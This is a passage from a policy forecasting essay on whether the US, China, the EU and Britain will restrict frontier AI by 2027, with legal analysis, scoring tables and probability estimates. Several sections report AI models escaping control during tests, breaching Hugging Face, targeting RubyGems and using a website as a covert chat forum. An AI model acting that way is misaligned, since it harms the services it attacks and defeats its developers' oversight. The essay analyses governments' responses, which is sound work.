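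Scher works for an institute that favours a halt, so this reading of free speech law may be slightly optimistic. Mark and Scher stress that the question is open, because the best-known case on whether software counts as speech, which concerned a 1990s encryption program, never reached the Supreme Court. The point about Congress is more reliable, and it counts against the policy they discuss.

### Who can act without Congress

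The president has the most power to act alone, but so far has not wanted to use it to restrict AI. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Mark and Scher think emergency powers might allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance quoted by Newsweek, is less sure that any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide pause. A presidential order might therefore stop training for some weeks before a court ruled on its legality, long enough to count as a 30-day halt.

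The administration also tests some models informally, which is not the same as licensing them. Hawley has welcomed the testing but wants a law to make sure it continues. Informal testing is easy to expand after an accident, but a president can also easily drop it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act without a vote in Congress. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power is better suited to a company that misled its customers about safety than to one whose model escaped during a test. The investigation could lead to tighter standards for individual companies, but by itself it is the American equivalent of a safety review.

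States can pass their own reporting laws, and state and local authorities can refuse permits for data centres. A pause on new data centres somewhere in the United States seems much more likely than any of the three national outcomes. Such a pause would be a binding restriction, so a question worded only as "Will the United States restrict AI?" could resolve as yes because of one state's building rules.

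### Why the midterms brought no frontier AI law

Congress passed no frontier AI law before the election, although the reasoning that worked for Germany in 2011 suggests the timing favored a restriction. The first AI incidents became public in July, and new ones were still emerging in mid-September, when the governing party was about to lose both chambers.

One reason was the calendar. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess so that members could campaign, and it would not return until after the midterms. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the recess. The Senate had no finished bill. Kennedy planned to ask it to pass the company-controlled kill switch by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett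 and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that a wider bill would be "impossible" before the midterms.

Two weeks later, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed in time was a weak one on electricity costs.

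The other reason was that nobody who could act quickly wanted to. Trump had some power over AI companies but, unlike Angela Merkel in 2011, dismissed the danger. Republican leaders in Congress thought the companies could regulate themselves. The divisions within both parties also made it hard to judge whether politicians would lose votes by not acting.

The Republicans lost anyway, but inaction on AI may not have been the reason. Voters were also angry about the cost of living, and Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg even though her government had acted. The American case gives forecasters a reason to separate two effects of an approaching election. It can push a president or minister to issue an order, but it also leaves a legislature too little time to pass a law.

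### What changes in January 2027

Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and put bills to a vote. Hickenlooper wants the next Senate leader to have a "day-one plan" and suggests a special committee on AI. Van Hollen wants to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and create a committee drawn from both chambers. Slotkin would model such a committee on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. In late November, Democrats were still debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

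A new committee may slow things down at first, because it has to hire staff and settle disputes with existing committees. Schumer also led the Senate in 2023, when he organised private meetings on AI that produced a list of priorities in 2024 but no frontier AI law. Hickok and Rotenberg blame the secrecy for wasting an opportunity, but Republican control of the House at the time explains the lack of a law at least as well.

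Crises sometimes produce laws that both parties support. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which passed $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. However, the first two gave money to industries and regions. The gun law is the better comparison for a restriction on AI, and Congress rarely passes such laws.

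The November 2028 presidential election is too far away to add much to a forecast for 2027. Hickenlooper calls the next two years an "audition" for the Democrats. The party might want a law to show voters, or it might prefer to pass a strict bill, let Trump veto it and campaign on the veto. The veto strategy becomes more attractive as the election approaches, so a compromise is probably more likely in 2027 than in 2028.

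### Forecasts for the three outcomes

The estimates below are for national decisions by the end of 2027.

| Outcome | What favours it | What blocks it | What would change the forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Public support, bills from both parties, low cost to developers | The filibuster, a possible veto, the dispute over state laws | A deal on state laws, or Trump endorsing a bill | 16% |
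| Licensing before release | Democratic support for compulsory testing, distrust of the companies | The veto, the industry's stake, fear of China, the need for a new law | A disaster caused by a released model, with Republican leaders calling for approval before release | 1% |
| Halt to frontier training for 30 days | Support from some senators and AI company employees, possible emergency powers | The president's opposition, fear of China, doubtful legal authority | Many deaths, or an agreement with China that both sides can check | 1% |

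The first estimate is the product of three judgements. Congress has perhaps a one in three chance of passing a frontier AI safety law in 2027. A law that passed would already have some Republican support, so it seems to have about a 60% chance of taking effect. It might have an 80% chance of requiring reports of serious incidents. Multiplying these gives 16%, about half the starting estimate of 30%. If Trump publicly backed a particular bill, the first two figures might rise to 60% and 95%, and the result to about 46%.

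The estimate for licensing falls from 5% to 1% because licensing faces every obstacle that a reporting law does and gives the president and the industry much stronger reasons to object. A compulsory testing law counts as licensing, whatever Congress calls it, if it bars developers from releasing a model that fails, and as a tighter standard if they can still release it.

The estimate for a halt stays at 1%. Trump's opposition would justify a lower figure, but a halt is the only one of the three outcomes that might not need Congress, and Trump can change position quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable global pause that included China, but he thinks one is unlikely. Without China, an American halt would probably need a disaster at home bad enough to make the president fear AI more than a Chinese lead.

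If Congress passed the Lieu and Moran bill, there would be reason to raise the estimate for a halt in later years, because a department could then order a shutdown without returning to Congress. The bill's wording would determine whether the department could stop training runs as well as finished models. A forecast that runs into 2029 also needs a higher estimate for licensing, since a new president will take office that January and may not share Trump's objections.

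## Apply the factors to China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China and the European Union already had binding rules for AI models when the incidents of July 2026 came to light. Britain had no general AI law, and the United States had only state laws. The three questions asked about the United States therefore need some changes. For example, China has required approval before release since 2023, so it makes little sense to ask whether it will start.

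### China

Chinese rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must register any public-facing model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. Chinese regulations also require companies to report incidents.

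This amounts to licensing before release, but for a different purpose than American safety advocates intend. Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and they recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risks. The rules cover services offered to the public, so they would probably not have applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing.

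Beyond its licensing rules, China has made detailed plans for AI emergencies. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Official guidelines issued that September sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The guidelines are advisory, so they are not a restriction, but they could shorten the time between an accident and an order restricting AI.

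In China, the five factors mostly count against a lasting restriction. The country has a large industrial stake in AI, with developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and a long pause would set back its effort to catch up with the United States. If regulators withdrew one company's model, users could switch to another Chinese one. China has little independent opposition, although well-connected scientists can raise concerns. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, for example, signed an international statement in 2024 calling for AI emergency preparedness. China has no competitive national elections and few formal veto points, so its leaders can quickly impose or lift a restriction, or do nothing.

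Fukushima is the best test of how they use that freedom. On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake, the State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approvals for new reactors and ordered safety checks. Work on reactors already under construction largely continued. On 24 October 2012 the State Council let approvals resume, but limited them to coastal sites until 2015.

China would have scored four points out of ten under the rules applied to seven countries in March 2011. It gets none for industrial stake, because it has nuclear weapons, and none for opposition or electoral timing. It gets two for veto points. It also gets two for substitutes, because nuclear power supplied only about 2% of its electricity and it had plenty of coal. Four is just below the threshold, so the score correctly predicts that China would not adopt a ban or phase-out. China is a slightly fairer test than the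 original seven countries, because the factors came mainly from research on democracies. But the score does not count temporary halts, and China's main response was a 19-month halt.

China was also the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. In both cases officials acted within days, although no opposition party or election forced them to, and neither halt became a permanent ban. This suggests that a Chinese restriction is likely to come early and be temporary, though two cases are limited evidence and China had a rival jet to promote when it grounded the MAX. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to stop registering new models while existing services keep running. Regulators could probably do this without a new law.

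The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress, which chooses the national leadership, in the autumn of 2027. Before then, officials may want to avoid economic disruption, or they may be more eager to prevent an embarrassing accident. The nuclear case gives no reason to expect a freeze on decisions, because China resumed nuclear approvals two weeks before the 2012 congress opened. The congress is therefore a poor reason to change a forecast in either direction. Politburo statements and draft standards are probably better signs of what regulators will do.

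China seems to have about a 3% chance of suspending approvals of new frontier models for at least 30 days by the end of 2027, and less than a 1% chance of halting training for that long. If an AI failure killed hundreds of people, a reasonable estimate for a suspension of approvals would be 25%. Without such a disaster, compulsory tests for catastrophic risks are more likely than a suspension, at perhaps 20%, because they would extend a procedure that companies already follow. All these figures are judgements.

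### The European Union

The EU has less to lose from restricting frontier models because most of the leading developers are American. Its best-known developer is the French company Mistral AI. European leaders want a larger industry, which would give the EU more to lose from future restrictions. In October 2025 the European Commission launched competitions to develop frontier models, which its technology chief announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) describes another attempt to catch up, in December 2026.

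For now, European developers could gain if the Commission restricted an American model, since some customers would need a replacement. But many European businesses rely on American models, and they would lose if the replacement were worse. These businesses would find an order against one model much easier to accept than an order against every frontier model.

Opposition to AI in the EU is organised but has no mass movement behind it. Green parties and their allies won 53 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament in 2024. The Greens have long experience of turning campaigns into laws, but they were not founded to oppose AI in the way that the German Greens were founded to oppose nuclear power. In November 2026 three campaign groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, urging them to enforce the AI Act fully and to remove models from the market if necessary.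 Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also asks for the ability to check what developers say about their own models.

#### Powers already in force

A new EU law needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and the support of most member governments. The Commission can use its existing powers under the AI Act without going through these steps. Under *Article 93* of the act, it can request that a developer reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

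A binding promise to improve security therefore seems much more likely than a withdrawal. The promise would be a tighter standard rather than a restriction, unless it also limited who could use the model.

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The timing was a coincidence, since the date was already in the law. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A company with €50 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined €1.5 billion, which might be less than it would lose by withdrawing its best model.

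A shortage of staff may limit enforcement as much as the law does. Before its enforcement powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission had the legal powers but needed to give the Office more resources, expertise and political support.

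#### What the Commission did after the incidents

The Commission responded with questions:

- **September:** A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. By then the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Soares.
- **9 October:** The Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on models escaping control, as the European Commission notes.
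- **October:** The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches, having found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).
- **November:** It asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to Uuk.
- **December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

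All of this is the equivalent of a safety review after a nuclear accident. Even a formal investigation would not restrict anything by itself.

The Commission's main legal problem is that the AI Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If so, a company could break the law by failing to contain a model properly before release. Some lawyers disagree. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A decision on those grounds could lead to a fine even if there is no released model to withdraw.

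Reporting is also incomplete. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report when its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems or used a German-language website as a makeshift chat forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

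#### Pressure to loosen the Act

The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the Commission still began enforcing the rules on frontier models that August. The Parliament passed a package of changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Member governments gave final approval on 29 June. The package postponed rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

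A forecaster who heard only that the EU was "weakening the AI Act" could easily miss this difference. The vote also doesn't clearly measure support for lighter regulation, because the same package banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Grok scandal in January had led to demands for such a ban, which applied from 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal began.

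The ban shows how the EU can restrict a use of AI quickly despite its many veto points. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, so negotiators could add the ban to a law they were already discussing. Few politicians wanted to defend the practice, and most AI companies lost little from the ban. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would face much stronger opposition, and there is no similar law under negotiation to add it to.

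The Commission seems about 80% likely to open a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of March 2027. It seems only about 3% likely to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a frontier model by the end of 2027. The EU seems less than 1% likely to pass a new law by then that requires licensing or halts frontier training, because there is so little time to propose and pass one.

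### The United Kingdom

Britain's government could pass an AI law more easily than the EU or the United States could. Labour has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill but not block it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Britain had no general AI law.

Few veto points make a law possible, but the government still has to want one, and British governments have also wanted AI investment. In September 2025 American technology companies announced that they would invest about £31 billion in Britain, much of it in data centres. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London. A strict law might push some of that work abroad, while most frontier training by American companies would continue in the United States.

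By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had supported a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is a sizeable lobby, but the United Kingdom has no mass movement comparable to the German campaign against nuclear power. Ministers also have little electoral reason to hurry, because the next general election need not take place until August 2029.

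The UK government relies heavily on its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, which tests frontier models by agreement with developers but cannot block a release. In October 2026 it renewed its partnership with its Canadian counterpart, with plans to share information on risks and to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, 2026, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*). The institute could make a law more likely by finding a danger serious enough to justify one, or less likely by reassuring ministers that they don't need one. So far, reassurance seems closer to what has happened.

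Voluntary pledges have a similar effect. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible AI. King Charles had invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the text. A pledge drafted by a foundation is not a restriction, though the headline of LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* could suggest that the government had acted.

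The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament to pass a new law if an event threatens serious harm to people, the environment or national security. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. It is unclear whether an AI incident would meet the test, and a halt imposed this way would barely reach the 30 days used in the forecast question.

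The starting estimate for an incident reporting law was 30% within a year. An estimate of 20% by the end of 2027 seems better for Britain, because the government has had the votes to pass such a law since 2024 and has not done so. Licensing before release seems about 2% likely, and a halt to frontier training less than 1%.

### The Paris Call and the French election

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a joint declaration on the safety of frontier AI. The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. The first, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries and ten companies, and notes that others can still join. The next day's version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each:

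| Signatories | On both lists | Only on the first | Only on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | Sakana AI | None |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussion. Britain's signature is a small change of direction, because in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier AI summit in Paris. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) confirms that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the November meeting.

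The Paris Call is a political pledge with no penalties. In its most useful promise, developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The 2026 breakouts happened at that stage, which the European and Chinese rules either do not clearly cover or do not cover at all. The developers also promise to disclose known risks and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion.

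The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little in a country like Britain, which has few such standards for frontier models. On incident reports, the signatories recognise "the value of" stronger arrangements and propose to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

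A forecaster should therefore not count the Paris Call as a restriction in any country that signed it. It might make a later law slightly more likely, because governments have now publicly agreed that incident reporting is urgent. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An agreement there would matter more if it included the United States and China.

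France votes for a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot stand again. His successor could be less interested in the Paris Call and could drop it without asking parliament. The election is less likely to lead to a French restriction on frontier models, because the AI Act sets EU-wide rules and the Commission enforces them against developers. France also cannot block a new EU law on its own. The election would justify a higher estimate of the chance of a restriction only if the main candidates disagreed about restricting AI and the likely winner could persuade other governments to act.

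### The four jurisdictions compared

The table applies the earlier scoring rules to AI as of July 2026, with points in brackets. Substitutes get one point everywhere, because existing models only partly replace new ones.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial stake | Leading developers (0) | Major developers (0) | Smaller developers (1) | Some frontier work, mostly foreign-owned (1) |
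| Substitutes | Existing models (1) | Existing models (1) | Existing models (1) | Existing models (1) |
| Opposition | Active campaigns, but both parties divided (1) | Little independent opposition (0) | Greens and campaign groups, no mass movement (0) | A parliamentary lobby, no mass movement (0) |
| Veto points for a new law | Senate minority and president (0) | None formally outside the leadership's control (2) | Parliament and member governments (0) | None that can block the government for long (2) |
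| Electoral timing | Midterms in just over three months (2) | No competitive national election (0) | No EU-wide election until 2029 (0) | No general election due until 2029 (0) |
| **Total out of ten** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **4** |
| Binding rules before July 2026 | State laws, such as California's on incident reports | Assessment before release, incident reporting | AI Act | No general AI law |
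| Position by early December 2026 | Subpoenas to developers, bills in Congress | 2023 approval rules in force, Paris Call not signed | Information requests, formal investigations in preparation | Paris Call signed, voluntary testing continues |

Every total is below five, so the score predicts no new restriction anywhere. That was correct for the United States, the EU and Britain, which had not restricted frontier models in response to the incidents by early December. The question is less useful for China, where companies already needed approval before release. But simply predicting no restriction in every country would have been just as accurate.

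The score does worse at predicting how far each government went. The EU has the lowest total, yet by December it was preparing to use powers that could remove a model from the market. Britain and the United States have the highest totals, and neither had a comparable procedure for frontier models. The ranking depends on the kind of decision being forecast. If we score veto points for action under existing law instead of for a new law, the EU gains two points and ties with Britain and the United States.

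Existing rules explain the pattern better. Each government mostly used the tools it already had. The American consumer protection agency sent subpoenas, the EU's AI Office sent questions under the AI Act, and Britain relied on its testing institute and on pledges. It would have helped a forecaster to write down the current rule and who could act under it before scoring anything, which is the first step of the veto-point procedure.

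The five factors do not explain very well why the EU and China adopted those rules without waiting for an AI disaster. The EU's small stake in frontier models may have made the AI Act easier to pass, but China has a large stake and still requires approval, mainly because its leaders want to control what people read.

A more harmful accident would be a better test. The United States and Britain score as slightly more likely to impose restrictions, but the powers governments already have suggest that China or the EU would be the first to stop a model's release. If the accident involved a model already on the market, the forecast based on existing powers seems more likely to be right.
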